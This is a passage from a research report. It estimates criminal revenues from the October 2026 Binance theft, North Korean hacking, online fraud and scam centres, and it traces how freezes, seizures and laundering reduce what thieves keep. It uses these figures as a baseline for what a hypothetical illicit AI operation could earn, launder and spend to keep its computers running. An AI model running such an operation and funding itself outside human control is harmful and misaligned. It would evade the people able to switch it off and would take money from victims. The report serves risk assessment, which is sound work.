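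TRM attributed the theft to North Korea "with high confidence" within hours, and named a hacking unit that American investigators call TraderTraitor. Jonathan Levin, the head of Chainalysis, thought the same group was probably responsible. A third tracing firm, Elliptic, linked one of the wallets that received the coins to the earlier theft from Bitget. The FBI also attributed the theft to North Korea on 31 October, after working with the Secret Service and the criminal investigators of the US tax authority, according to Radcliffe in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. The FBI had already blamed TraderTraitor for the Bybit theft.

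North Korea denies involvement. Kim Yo Jong, the sister of the country's leader, called the FBI's announcement "a trite provocation" (Kim and Kim, 2026, *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack*). The denial is weak evidence, since the country has mostly denied its part in other attacks too. The agreement between the three firms is also somewhat weaker evidence than three separate findings would be, because they all study the same public ledgers and look for the same habits. Before any of the firms had given a view, someone suggested North Korea to White, who answered "very likely" because almost every theft of this size turns out to be North Korean. The FBI's finding is better evidence, since the FBI can draw on sources that tracing firms don't have. If all of these attributions were wrong, the total for North Korea would halve, but the theft would still show how much someone can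 steal at once.

ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026) doesn't mention AI, and neither do White's account or TRM's summary of the theft. All three date from the first days, before Binance had established how the thieves got in, so the omission isn't strong evidence that AI played no part. North Koreans have used AI in other schemes. Fortune's 2025 report describes citizens who took jobs at crypto companies and used AI to pretend that they were working from another country, and North Korean hackers have also impersonated people on deepfaked video calls. None of these accounts attributes a particular share of the money to AI.

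So far, the largest theft on record looks like human work, and it belongs in the baseline for estimating AI uplift.

### The organisation behind the thefts

Several hacking groups carry out North Korea's thefts, and samczsun's *Demystifying the North Korean Threat* traces them, including TraderTraitor, to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the country's military intelligence agency. The most famous is the Lazarus Group, which the security firm Novetta identified in 2016 while studying the 2014 attack on the film company Sony Pictures. Early North Korean operations, such as a 2013 attack that paralysed the servers of South Korean financial institutions, often did damage without bringing in much money. The United States and outside experts now describe theft as a main source of foreign currency for the heavily sanctioned country. According to White, American officials estimated in 2023 that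 cybercrime funded about half of its ballistic missile programme.

The Munitions Industry Department, a separate body that runs the nuclear missile programme, supplies most of the country's remote IT workers. These North Koreans get jobs at foreign companies under false identities and earn wages for the state. TRM's $12.8 billion covers stolen cryptocurrency, so their wages come on top of it. Some workers at crypto companies have also used what they learned there to help with large thefts.

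Because its thefts and wages are under common direction, North Korea counts as one enterprise, and a far bigger one than any ransomware gang. It is also much better protected from the police. Police could ruin LockBit's income by seizing its servers, but nobody can do the same to an intelligence agency in Pyongyang. After the Binance theft, the FBI published a list of addresses and asked exchanges and other crypto firms to block them, which targets the coins rather than the thieves. The US Justice Department's programme against North Korea's illicit income concentrates on people inside the United States who help, because those are the people it can arrest.

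State backing helps the thieves mostly before and after a theft, and does little during the 20 minutes in which the coins move. A government can pay skilled people through long periods without a successful theft, and it can wait months or years to use what they take. An illicit AI operation would have no such backer. Somebody would have to keep its computers running in the meantime, and any company that rented them to it could switch them off. North Korea's record is therefore better evidence of how much a skilled thief can take than of whether a thief without state backing could survive on the proceeds.

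### Past records as forecasts

Even the largest crypto thefts have been poor guides to how much a thief could take. Thieves took $620 million from Ronin in March 2022 and, within three years, $1.5 billion from Bybit, 2.4 times as much. Morris called the Bybit theft the largest heist in history of any kind. The Binance theft broke that record 20 months later and was 4.2 times as large.

North Korea has twice stolen a multiple of the existing record with human staff, which counts against reading the record as a ceiling. The second time, if the FBI is right, TraderTraitor broke its own record, having carried out both the Bybit and Binance thefts. The unit is unlikely to have become four times as skilled in 20 months. More likely, it found a way into a larger balance.

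Past records are also a poor guide to a normal year, and have often been both too high as a forecast and too low as a limit within the same two years. Thefts fell in 2023 after the record year of 2022. After Bybit, North Korea took only about $500 million in the rest of 2025, by Chainalysis's count. Someone who had budgeted for one Bybit a year would have been badly short by that December, and short again in the following September.

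The two records could be luck. If the distribution of theft sizes never changed, the nth theft would have a 1/n chance of being the largest so far. If about 20 of TRM's 100 incidents fall between Bybit and Binance inclusive, which is roughly the average pace, the chance of at least two new records among those 20 is about 2%. That is a reason to doubt that the distribution stayed the same, but not a strong one, because the two records prompted the calculation. There are also obvious reasons why thefts might have grown, such as larger exchanges and more selective thieves.

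The same two jumps also give a rough idea of how large the next record might be, if the largest thefts follow a power law. The standard estimate of the exponent a is the number of jumps divided by the sum of their natural logarithms:

a = 2 / (ln 2.4 + ln 4.2) ≈ 2 / (0.88 + 1.44) ≈ 0.86

With that exponent, the next record would have a 55% chance (2^(−0.86)) of being at least double the Binance theft and a 14% chance of being at least ten times as large. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on two data points, which are compatible with any exponent from about 0.1 to 2.4. At 2.4, the chance of a doubling falls to 19%.

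If the exponent is below 1, the distribution has no finite average, so a yearly average never settles on a value, however many years it covers. Sooner or later a single theft is large enough to move it, which is roughly what happened on 29 October. Real thefts can't follow such a distribution at every size, because a theft ten times the size of Binance's would be about $64 billion, and there are few places to steal that much from.

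### What limits a single theft

A thief can take no more than the balance within reach. When Binance let customers withdraw again on 1 November, after the theft, they took out $4.649 billion in the first nine and a half hours and deposited $1.01 billion. The net outflow of $3.64 billion was 2.1% of Binance's reported $171 billion in assets, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Reports $3.64 Billion in Outflows After Withdrawal Restart* (2026). The theft, the largest in crypto history, therefore took about 3.7% of what the exchange held.

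In principle a much larger theft is possible, since Binance's whole balance is 27 times the amount stolen. In practice an exchange tries to keep most of its coins offline and holds what it needs for customer withdrawals in hot wallets. The rush on 1 November showed that an exchange of Binance's size has to be able to pay out billions in half a day. As long as customers expect quick withdrawals, a few per cent of the total has to stay where software can move it.

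Cold wallets don't firmly limit theft either, since the $1.46 billion stolen from Bybit came out of one. A thief can reach what an exchange keeps in its hot wallets, and sometimes more, depending on how the exchange guards the rest.

If the withdrawals from Binance stopped because the thieves had emptied the wallets they could get into, a faster or more skilful thief with the same access would have taken the same $6.36 billion. If Binance cut them off partway, its reaction time set the limit, and at up to $300 million a minute, a few more minutes could have brought in another billion dollars. Speed would gain an illicit AI operation nothing in the first case but possibly a lot in the second. Knowing the balances in those wallets just before 4:05 p.m. would settle which case applies.

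Falling prices also shrink every exchange's balance in dollars, as in 2023, and an exchange that has lost billions has good reason to keep less of its money in hot wallets. Thieves had broken the record partly by moving to richer targets, from a network built for a video game to a large exchange and then to the largest one. Since there is no larger exchange to target, a theft several times the size of Binance's would have to take a much bigger share of one exchange's coins, or hit several exchanges at once, before the others had time to react.

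## The income of organised fraud

Fraudsters can target the savings of almost anyone who answers a message and the bank accounts of companies that pay invoices, a much larger pool of money than ransomware gangs or exchange thieves can reach. Victims reported $17.7 billion in losses to online fraud in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). That is nearly three times the $6.36 billion that thieves took from Binance in October 2026, and about twenty times what all ransomware gangs take in a year. The total covers only victims who complained to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), most of them Americans.

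Fraud is also the hardest of the three crimes to measure. Ransoms and stolen coins leave a record on a public ledger, but fraud victims also pay by bank transfer, card, cheque, gift card and cash, and no outsider can add those payments up. Some victims are too ashamed to report the crime, and others don't know they have been cheated. In 2025 an FBI programme called Operation Level Up contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment scams, and 78% of them did not know they were being scammed.

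### What victims report

In an investment scam, victims pay into a fake fund or trading platform that shows them invented profits. Romance scammers pretend to be in a relationship with the victim. These two categories overlap, since many cryptocurrency investment scams begin on dating apps. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a colleague, supplier or lawyer so that a company or a house buyer sends a genuine payment to the wrong account. Impersonation scammers claim to be technical support staff or government officials.

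The table gives the losses that victims reported to the FBI for each kind. The last row also includes complaints about other online crimes, such as hacking.

| Kind of fraud | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $4.57 billion | $6.57 billion | $8.65 billion | +89% |
| Business email compromise | $2.95 billion | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion | +3% |
| Technical support | $0.92 billion | $1.46 billion | $2.13 billion | +131% |
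| Romance | $0.65 billion | $0.67 billion | $0.93 billion | +42% |
| Government impersonation | $0.39 billion | $0.41 billion | $0.80 billion | +102% |
| All complaints | $12.5 billion | $16.6 billion | $20.9 billion | +67% |

Cryptocurrency schemes accounted for $7.2 billion of the investment losses in 2025, more than any other scheme in the FBI's data. People aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion across all crimes, or about $38,000 per complaint, compared with about $5,000 for people in their twenties. We would expect this gap if a victim's savings largely determine how much a scammer can take.

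In fraud, the victim's loss is close to the criminal's gross take, because the loss is the money the victim paid. This isn't true of everything in the FBI's total. Victims of data breaches, for example, reported $435 million in losses, and it isn't clear that most of that money went to the intruders.

### Scaling the complaints up to the world

The most careful attempt at a worldwide total is the GovAI report of March 2026. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates, taking seven directly from other organisations and calculating 20 from other people's data. Existing estimates run from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year.

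The top of that range comes from three models that the think tank RAND published in 2018. The highest estimate is $22.5 trillion, or about 22% of world output. Lukosiute and colleagues have very little confidence in these models as measures of actual losses. Two of them add up what attackers could destroy or steal if every attack succeeded, and one of those two counts every asset a company owns, which RAND acknowledged would include a cornfield. The third extrapolates from about 900 incidents serious enough to enter a commercial database, on the assumption that every company in an industry suffers comparable losses.

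The other widely used method starts from the FBI's complaints. It divides the reported losses by the share of crimes that victims report, then multiplies by 3.8, the ratio of the world's economy to America's. For 2024 that gives

$16.6 billion ÷ 0.10 × 3.8 = $631 billion

if victims report 10% of cybercrimes, and

$16.6 billion ÷ 0.90 × 3.8 = $70 billion

if they report 90%. Lukosiute and colleagues call the 90% rate extreme and use it only to find a lower bound. The 10% comes from a remark by the head of IC3 in 2016, who put the share of victims who complain at 10% to 12% without a clear basis. Britain's National Crime Agency estimates 14%, which would give $451 billion.

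So one poorly measured number changes the estimate by a factor of nine. It also multiplies every change in the data. Replacing the FBI's 2024 total with its 2025 total raises reported losses by $4.3 billion and the higher estimate by $162 billion, to $793 billion.

There is another assumption in the calculation, which is that victims who stay silent lose as much on average as those who complain. People who lose their retirement savings are presumably likelier to complain than people who lose $50. If a share r of victims report, and the others lose on average a fraction s of what the reporters lose, the right multiplier for under-reporting is

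1 + s(1 − r)/r

With r at 10% and s at 1, the multiplier is 10, as above. With s at one quarter, it falls to 3.25, and the worldwide total for 2024 falls from $631 billion to $205 billion. The value of one quarter is only an illustration, since nobody seems to have measured s well, but the total would be uncertain even with a reliable reporting rate.

Ransomware allows a rough check on underreporting, because ransoms are also counted separately. Victims reported $12.5 million in ransomware losses to IC3 in 2024, while the US Treasury's count from bank reports came to $734 million, about 59 times as much. The FBI warns that its ransomware figure is artificially low, since some victims give no loss amount and others report directly to a field office. Companies that pay ransoms also have their own reasons for silence, so the factor of 59 can't be applied to fraud losses. But the right multiplier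 evidently varies widely between crimes, and a single factor of ten is probably wrong for most of them.

Scaling by the size of the economy is even cruder. It assumes that fraudsters take the same share of income everywhere, and it counts some victims twice because IC3 accepts complaints from abroad. Complainants outside the United States accounted for almost $1.6 billion of the 2025 losses, so excluding them before multiplying by 3.8 would lower the result by about 8%.

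### The GovAI estimate

Lukosiute and colleagues prefer surveys, which ask a random sample of people whether they have been victims and so don't rely on victims filing complaints. Their total has three parts.

For individuals, they use a survey by Breen, Herley and Redmiles, who asked about 10,000 American adults in the summer of 2020 about six kinds of cybercrime. Multiplying the share of people who suffered each crime by the average loss, and adding the six results, gives $49 per adult per year. The authors then adjust for inflation (1.25), divide by the share of cybercrime that the six kinds represent (30%), and multiply by the number of American adults (267 million) and by 3.8 for the world:

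$49 × 1.25 ÷ 0.30 × 267 million × 3.8 ≈ $207 billion

They round this to $200 billion a year, all of it money that leaves victims and reaches criminals.

The 30% is a weak point. It is the six crimes' share of IC3 complaints in 2019, and the GovAI report puts that share at 14% for 2024. With 14%, the same formula gives about $444 billion. The six crimes also leave out investment fraud, the largest item in the FBI's data, so the estimate of investment scam losses comes entirely from dividing by this share.

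Bank and card fraud contributes $38 of the $49, but only about 1.1% of the survey's 10,000 respondents had lost money that way. The worldwide figure therefore depends mostly on what roughly 110 Americans remembered losing. Card fraud is also a different business from running scam centres, and much of it may be the work of small-time thieves.

For businesses, the paper uses a British government survey of 2,180 companies. In the previous year, 43% had suffered a breach or attack, and 16% of those had a bad outcome such as stolen money or lost files. The worst incident cost those companies £8,260 on average, or about $726 per company across the whole sample. The paper multiplies this by 3 to allow for incidents other than the worst, by 1.4 million British companies, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 for the world. The result is about $176 billion, which the paper rounds up to $200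 billion.

The factor of 3 is their own judgement. If the worst incident were the only one that cost anything, the result would be about $59 billion. If all of the roughly 20 attacks an affected company reports each year cost as much as the worst, it would be about $1.2 trillion. The true figure is probably nearer the lower one, because a few bad incidents tend to account for most of the cost, but the survey data aren't enough to tell how near.

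Three market research firms put worldwide spending on cybersecurity in 2024 at between $155 billion and $244 billion. The estimate of defence costs uses $200 billion as a midpoint and assumes that half of it pays for prevention, which gives $100 billion. The other half would pay for cleaning up after attacks, which the business figure already covers.

These parts add up to about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The interval comes from judgement rather than a statistical calculation, so it is best read as an informed guess about the order of magnitude.

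Criminals receive only some of this money. None of the $100 billion spent on defence reaches them. Of the $200 billion for businesses, about $125 billion goes to repairs and other remediation, which leaves $75 billion that might have gone to criminals. Even that is probably too high, because the British survey's cost categories don't exactly match those in the GovAI report. Adding the $200 billion from individuals gives a gross take of at most $275 billion, or 55% of the headline figure. If the same share held across the interval, criminals would receive between $55 billion and $550 billion a year.

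### Scam centres

The total above covers every kind of online criminal, from card thieves to ransomware gangs. The most useful figures on organised fraud are for the scam centres of Southeast Asia, which the FBI holds largely responsible for cryptocurrency investment fraud against Americans.

Some published estimates count what victims in a region lose to any fraudster, while others count what scam centres earn from victims anywhere. If a centre in Cambodia cheats a pensioner in Ohio, the money counts towards the centres' earnings but not towards Asia's losses.

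The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2024) estimated that victims in East and Southeast Asia lost between $18 billion and $37 billion to scams in 2023, and attributed a high proportion of those losses to organised groups in Southeast Asia. *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) reports a newer UNODC estimate of $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion for 2025, covering a region that now includes Australia and New Zealand.

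The newer figure is a rough check on the FBI calculation. That region's economies are together about as large as America's. If Americans lost as much, the $17.7 billion in online fraud that IC3 recorded would be 16% to 20% of the true amount, a little above the British estimate of the reporting rate. The agreement is mildly reassuring but not independent confirmation, because Lukosiute and colleagues classify UNODC's earlier estimate as also starting from victims' reports.

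Researchers estimate the scam centres' income by multiplying the number of workers by what each one brings in. The United Nations has estimated that criminals may be holding around 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia and forcing them to run scams. An appendix to the GovAI report compares several estimates of the centres' total income.

| Estimate | Method | Revenue per year |
|---|---|---|
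| UNODC | Workers in ten Southeast Asian countries × average proceeds | $27.4 billion to $36.5 billion |
| United States Institute of Peace | Workers worldwide × $350 a day | $63.9 billion |
| Lukosiute and colleagues, from quotas | 370,000 to 500,000 workers × $25,000 to $50,000 a month | $111 billion to $300 billion |
| Lukosiute and colleagues, from ransoms | The same workers × the price of releasing or selling one | $0.7 billion to $35 billion |

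Former workers say their bosses set monthly quotas, which almost certainly overstate earnings. One woman who brought in more than $30,000 a month was among her boss's best earners, so an average of $25,000 is hard to believe. The quotas may exist mainly to frighten workers.

The estimate from ransoms infers revenue from the payments bosses sometimes take to release a worker or sell the worker to another gang. A boss who cares only about money should accept no less than the worker would have earned for him. The estimate also assumes, on little evidence, that a worker stays for about a year. This method probably understates revenue, because the price of a worker should reflect what the boss expects to have left after paying for food, guards and buildings.

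The authors' intuition is that the true figure lies between $35 billion, the top of the ransom range, and $111 billion, the bottom of the quota range. The lower part looks better supported because the quotas are so doubtful. But nobody has found a source for the $350 a day, and UNODC hasn't explained how it calculated its average proceeds. Africanews' *UN warns on global crime expansion* (2025) reports that scam centres make just under $40 billion a year in profits, but that sum is so close to the top of UNODC's revenue range that "profits" probably means revenue.

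All of these estimates describe the industry in about 2023 or 2024. If losses have grown as much as UNODC's newer figure suggests, the centres now earn considerably more.

Another method is to trace cryptocurrency payments. *How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?* (Griffin and Mei, 2024) follows scammers' money on public ledgers, as other researchers have done with ransoms. It is one of the 27 sources Lukosiute and colleagues used. This method doesn't require guessing how many workers there are or what they earn. But it undercounts by missing victims who paid by bank transfer, and it can overcount because it treats everything that arrives in a suspicious wallet as the proceeds of crime. If scammers share a launderer with gamblers or drug dealers, the total includes other people's money.

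### What one enterprise earns

Revenue per centre is a better guide than the industry total to what a single illicit AI operation could match, though only a rough one. According to Africanews, UNODC counts hundreds of industrial-scale centres. If "hundreds" means 200 to 1,000, revenue of $40 billion comes to between $40 million and $200 million per centre. The ransomware gangs Akira and ALPHV took in about $40 million and $190 million a year, almost exactly the same range. The match is partly coincidence, because the number of centres is so vague, but a typical large fraud business doesn't seem to earn vastly more than a leading ransomware brand. Fraud is a much bigger market mainly because it has many more such businesses.

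Cases that police have solved fit the lower end. In December 2025 Indian police, working with the FBI, broke up a call-centre network near Delhi that had cheated more than 600 Americans out of about $48.7 million. A month earlier, American police arrested members of a network accused of taking more than $40 million from over 500 elderly people. Both cases average about $80,000 per victim. These sums cover only the victims investigators identified, and the FBI doesn't say how long the networks took to collect them, so they can't be converted into yearly incomes.

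The largest groups are probably much bigger than one centre, because one owner can run several. The best-known example is the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged its chairman, Chen Zhi, with directing scam compounds that used forced labour, and asked a court to let the government keep bitcoin worth billions of dollars. If the allegations are right, a single fraud enterprise can build up wealth comparable to what North Korea has stolen in crypto over a decade.

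Such a seizure measures what somebody owned on one day, not their income. The price of bitcoin has risen enormously since the early days of the scam industry, so coins worth billions today may have cost a fraction of that. A conglomerate with legal businesses also has other sources of money. On the other hand, the seizure leaves out whatever the owners had already spent.

Huione Guarantee was an online marketplace where criminals bought and sold services, especially money laundering. *UN: Transnational Cybercrime in Southeast Asia Hits Record High* (Shenawy, 2025) reports that it handled more than $24 billion over four years, or about $6 billion a year. That is the total that passed between buyers and sellers. Huione's own income would have been whatever it charged them, and the same stolen dollar may have passed through the market more than once.

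The boundaries between criminal enterprises are increasingly hard to draw. Delphine Schantz, UNODC's representative for the region, told reporters that the syndicates' operating model "looks like corporate franchising", with the same networks offering laundering, trafficking and stolen data to many groups. JURIST's *UN report exposes explosive growth of Southeast Asian crime syndicates* (2026) describes previously separate enterprises moving onto shared, centralised infrastructure. A scam centre that rents its workers, software and launderers resembles a ransomware affiliate more than an independent company. An illicit AI operation wouldn't need trafficked staff, but it might still have to buy some of the other services, whose sellers would take a share.

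### Has fraud reached a plateau?

Ransomware income has had no clear trend since 2020. Over the same period, the losses that victims report to the FBI rose every year, from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $6.9 billion in 2021, $10.3 billion in 2022, $12.5 billion in 2023, $16.6 billion in 2024 and $20.9 billion in 2025. They grew fivefold in five years, or about 38% a year. Growth has slowed from 64% in 2021 to 26% in 2025, but losses are still far from levelling off.

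Most of the growth in reported losses is probably real, though some of it is inflation and some may come from better reporting. The number of complaints rose by only 27%, from 791,790 in 2020 to 1,008,597 in 2025, so a greater willingness to complain does not seem to explain the growth. The average loss per complaint rose from about $5,300 to about $20,700. People with large losses may have kept quiet before and come forward now, but for that to explain the whole increase, the reported share of all the money lost would have had to rise fivefold. If victims report 14% of their losses now, they would have reported less than 3% in 2020.

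UNODC's figures also suggest growth, but they are weaker evidence. The Straits Times' *Scam losses soar in Asia* (2026) reports that losses more than tripled between 2023 and 2025, which compares the tops of the two estimated ranges. Comparing the bottom of the 2025 range with the top of the 2023 range gives a factor of 2.4, while comparing the top of the 2025 range with the bottom of the 2023 range gives 6.3. The 2025 estimate also adds Australia and New Zealand, but their populations are small compared with the rest of the region's, so they probably explain little of the increase. A change in how UNODC makes the estimate could explain more.

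Police action hasn't visibly stopped organised fraud from growing. American and Indian authorities have made more than 475 arrests in 27 joint operations against call centres since 2022, yet reported losses to technical support scams more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. Without the arrests, losses might have risen faster. In Southeast Asia, crackdowns have coincided with the syndicates' spread to other regions, which Benedikt Hofmann of UNODC calls partly "a hedging against future risks". The raid on LockBit ruined a brand that depended on the trust of affiliates and victims. Scam centres change their names all the time and can move to another country, so the same approach may do less damage to them.

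One kind of fraud, business email compromise, seems to have levelled off. Reported losses rose from $2.95 billion in 2023 to $3.05 billion in 2025, which is less than inflation, even though complaints rose by 15%. The average loss fell from about $137,000 to $123,000. As with ransomware, the victims are mostly organisations, which can train staff and change how they approve payments. Most of the money also moves by bank transfer, and the FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen transfers has in the past worked mainly on these cases. Investment fraud, where most of the money moves in cryptocurrency, grew by 89% over the same two years. This is what one would expect if the chance of a freeze limits how much fraudsters try to steal, but three years of data can't show that the payment method is the reason for the difference.

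## From money taken to money that can be spent

Bank freezes may already limit what fraudsters take from companies, and freezes and seizures also cost the Binance thieves almost half of what they stole. The tracing firm Elliptic puts the total stolen at $6.43 billion, slightly more than TRM's $6.36 billion because the two firms value the coins differently. By 20 November, three weeks after the theft, $2.85 billion of Elliptic's total, or 44%, had been frozen or seized, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026).

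The gross take overstates income because several deductions come between stealing money and spending it, in roughly this order. Issuers and exchanges freeze part of the stolen assets. Governments seize some, mostly assets already frozen. Launderers charge fees on the rest. The thief then gets less than the market price, because the coins have to be sold quickly or to buyers who suspect where they came from. Finally, some coins stay unspent because investigators are watching them. The remainder is kept revenue.

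### Why some coins could be stopped

Tether froze $971 million of its stablecoin 37 minutes after the thieves emptied most of the wallets, and Circle froze $823 million of its own three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Together they froze $1.8 billion within 40 minutes. TRM Labs put the frozen total at about $2.7 billion the day after the theft, and the official American figure had risen only to $2.9 billion by 23 November, so nearly all of the freezing happened in the first day or so.

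The issuers could act this fast because each stablecoin runs on a program that its issuer controls. The program records how many tokens each address holds, and the issuer can freeze the tokens at an address by adding it to a blocklist. The issuer also exchanges tokens for dollars, and it can refuse to do so for stolen ones.

Bitcoin and ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, have no issuer, so no company can block an address. Thousands of independently run computers check each transfer against the same rules, which require only that the sender hold the right cryptographic key. A day after the theft, the thieves still held about $2.4 billion in such assets, according to TRM Labs. Novaknown reported that these holdings consisted of more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin.

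There are partial exceptions. The security council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, used its emergency powers to move some of the stolen cryptocurrency into a protected wallet. An independent investigator known as SomaXBT values the amount moved at about $32 million, or 0.5% of the theft. An exchange can also freeze bitcoin or ether that a thief deposits with it, because the exchange then holds the coins.

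After the Bybit theft of February 2025, only about 3% of the stolen funds were frozen. The thieves had taken ether and tokens tied to it, so issuers could block very little. The difference between 3% and 44% probably comes mostly from which coins were in the wallets the thieves could reach. Speed may also have helped in the 44% case, where Circle blocked its tokens before the thieves had exchanged any of them, but two cases are too few to separate these explanations. Bybit looks like the more typical result. White writes that, apart from very quick freezes like those after Binance, nobody ever recovers most of what North Korea steals.

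### Frozen, seized and returned

A thief loses a frozen coin whether or not the victim gets it back. An estimate of kept revenue should therefore subtract everything frozen, while an estimate of the victim's loss should subtract only what is returned. After the Binance theft, about $2.9 billion was frozen and about $28 million was returned.

Binance's chance of recovering frozen coins depends on who froze them. White counts roughly $3 billion frozen, about $2.4 billion of it in Tether's and Circle's tokens. Those companies can destroy the frozen tokens and create new ones for Binance, and White thinks that money will almost certainly return. Other crypto services and networks froze the remaining $600 million or so. Some can stop a thief from moving coins but can't move the coins themselves, because only the thief has the key. Those coins may end up out of everyone's reach, in which case Binance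 loses more than North Korea gains.

Even the frozen assets have been slow to come back. Binance told reporters the day after the theft that it had begun recovering assets, according to CBS News' *How hard is it to recover the $6.3 billion hackers stole*. The first stolen assets were returned on 2 December, almost five weeks later. They were $27.8 million of USD1, a stablecoin that belongs to a crypto venture backed by the Trump family. BitGo, which issues USD1, could transfer the tokens without the holder's consent, according to The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026). The returned tokens were about 1% of the frozen assets and 0.4% of the theft.

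A few days earlier, Cabral (2026) had reported in *Binance lifts crypto withdrawal freeze as '$6.3bn theft recovery complete'* that the recovery was complete. That makes sense only if "recovery" means restoring customers' balances. Binance had replaced all the missing coins by 13 November, using its own money and two funds it keeps for emergencies.

The American seizures are easy to count twice because they overlap. On 12 November, *US authorities freeze billions in stolen Binance crypto* (Sinkewicz, 2026) put the frozen total at more than $2.7 billion. A court then authorised the government to seize or restrain over $1.2 billion of that total, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Court Authorizes Seizure or Restraint of More Than $1.2 Billion* (2026). On 23 November prosecutors asked a court for forfeiture, meaning legal ownership, of $1.17 billion in assets that were also already restricted,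 according to Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Seeks $1.17 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2026). The true share of the theft was about 45%, not the 79% ($5.1 billion) that results from adding the three sums.

Even the 45% combines frozen, seized and returned assets. The Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) gives $2.9 billion as the value of "freezing, seizing, and/or the return" of stolen assets, with no breakdown. Part of the recovery also depends on a private company, Circle, which has agreed to create replacement tokens if prosecutors win.

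On 18 November, Binance also obtained a worldwide freezing order from a court in Abu Dhabi, covering up to $6.5 billion and about 26,000 listed addresses. The $6.5 billion is the order's limit and doesn't show how much anyone has found. A court order can't stop transfers on the Bitcoin network, so this one will matter mainly when stolen coins reach a business that obeys courts.

### Selling what is left

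Subtracting the $2.85 billion from Elliptic's total leaves $3.58 billion that the thieves could still move. About $3.1 billion of that was still unlaundered on 6 November. By 20 November, Elliptic could see $2.35 billion in addresses it links to the theft.

That leaves $1.23 billion that was neither frozen nor in a linked address. Falling cryptocurrency prices probably explain part of the gap, because the $6.43 billion is based on prices when the coins were stolen and the $2.35 billion on later, lower prices. The rest may have gone to places that Elliptic no longer attributes to the thieves. The thieves could already have sold some of it, although Elliptic has seen few signs that they have turned their coins into usable cash.

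How much launderers are charging the Binance hackers isn't public, and losses on a forced sale are also hard to observe, but the price of bitcoin gives some idea of the risk of waiting to sell. Elliptic's figures for 20 November imply about $64,500 per bitcoin. Soon afterwards the price was about $58,400, according to the ticker on CoinLab's *Binance hackers mix 2,310 BTC ($149M) through coinjoins* (2026). At the lower price, the 18,270 bitcoin taken directly from Binance were worth about $111 million less. Prices can also rise, but a thief who needs the money soon can't wait for that.

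Those 18,270 bitcoin are also the best example of money that stays unspent. They had not moved since the night of the theft and were worth about $1.18 billion on 20 November, a third of everything the thieves could still move. The thieves may be afraid to touch coins that several tracing firms are watching, or they may be in no hurry, but we can't tell which from the ledger.

The thieves were much more active with the rest. By 20 November they had put at least $149 million of bitcoin through services that obscure where coins came from, about 90% of it in the last four days. CoinLab reports daily amounts of $30 million to $38 million for those days, averaging $33 million. At that rate, $3.58 billion would take 108 days. That fits Elliptic's expectation that the thieves will cash out over months, but they would still have to sell the coins afterwards, which could be slower.

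### A range for kept revenue

The table turns these figures into a range for what the Binance thieves might have available to spend after about a year. The first two rows are Elliptic's figures. The rest are assumptions, and each percentage applies to what remains after the row above it.

| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Gross take | $6.43 billion | $6.43 billion |
| Frozen or seized by 20 November | $2.85 billion | $2.85 billion |
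| Frozen or seized later | 20% | none |
| Laundering fees | 20% | 5% |
| Loss on forced sale | 15% | 5% |
| Unspent because watched | one third | none |
| **Kept revenue** | **$1.3 billion** | **$3.2 billion** |

In the low case the calculation is

($6.43 billion − $2.85 billion) × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.67 ≈ $1.3 billion

and in the high case

($6.43 billion − $2.85 billion) × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ $3.2 billion.

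So the thieves keep between 20% and 50% of the gross take. The low case assumes that the authorities freeze about another $0.7 billion, which is a lot compared with the few hundred million they added in the first three weeks after the initial freezes. But thieves are most exposed when they try to sell, and most of the selling hasn't happened yet. The one third is the share of the unfrozen money held in the untouched bitcoin, and it affects the result more than the other three assumptions. If the thieves spent those coins, the low case would rise to $1.9 billion.

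The high case also rests on a weak assumption, that the $1.23 billion missing from Elliptic's breakdown still belongs to the thieves at its original value. Counting only the $2.35 billion that Elliptic could see would lower the high case to $2.1 billion.

These percentages don't apply to other thefts. If only 3% were frozen, as after the Bybit theft, and the other assumptions stayed the same, the thieves would keep 35% to 88%, or $0.5 billion to $1.3 billion of a $1.46 billion theft. The top of that range equals the bottom of the range for Binance, although the Binance theft was more than four times as large. An estimate of what an illicit AI operation could keep therefore depends almost as much on the kind of assets stolen as on the amount.

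Timing matters as much as the final sum. Three weeks after the theft, some of the stolen assets were frozen, about $2.35 billion was in widely watched coins, and the thieves apparently had very little cash. North Korea can wait, but an illicit AI operation with monthly computer bills might not be able to.

### How much money launderers handle

Chainalysis estimates that launderers handled more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, of which $16.1 billion, about a fifth, went through Chinese-language networks. The $3.58 billion that was not frozen after Binance equals what all launderers handled in about 16 days, or what the Chinese-language networks handled in about 81 days.

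By this measure the industry could launder the money from a Binance-sized theft, though it would be a large job even for its biggest specialists. The comparison is rough. Launderers handled $82 billion, so their capacity is at least that large, but nobody knows how much spare capacity they had. If the total counts the same dollar each time it passes through another launderer, it overstates how much separate money they can process. The figure also leaves out money that criminals launder only through banks, cash or goods, which probably includes much of the income from fraud.

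Spare laundering capacity would matter more to an illicit AI operation than total capacity. The operation would compete with scam centres, ransomware gangs and North Korea for the same services, and a launderer with plenty of customers has no reason to cut its fees. A newcomer might also have to pay more than a regular customer, since launderers can cheat clients who cannot go to the police.

### Attacks scale and cash-out doesn't

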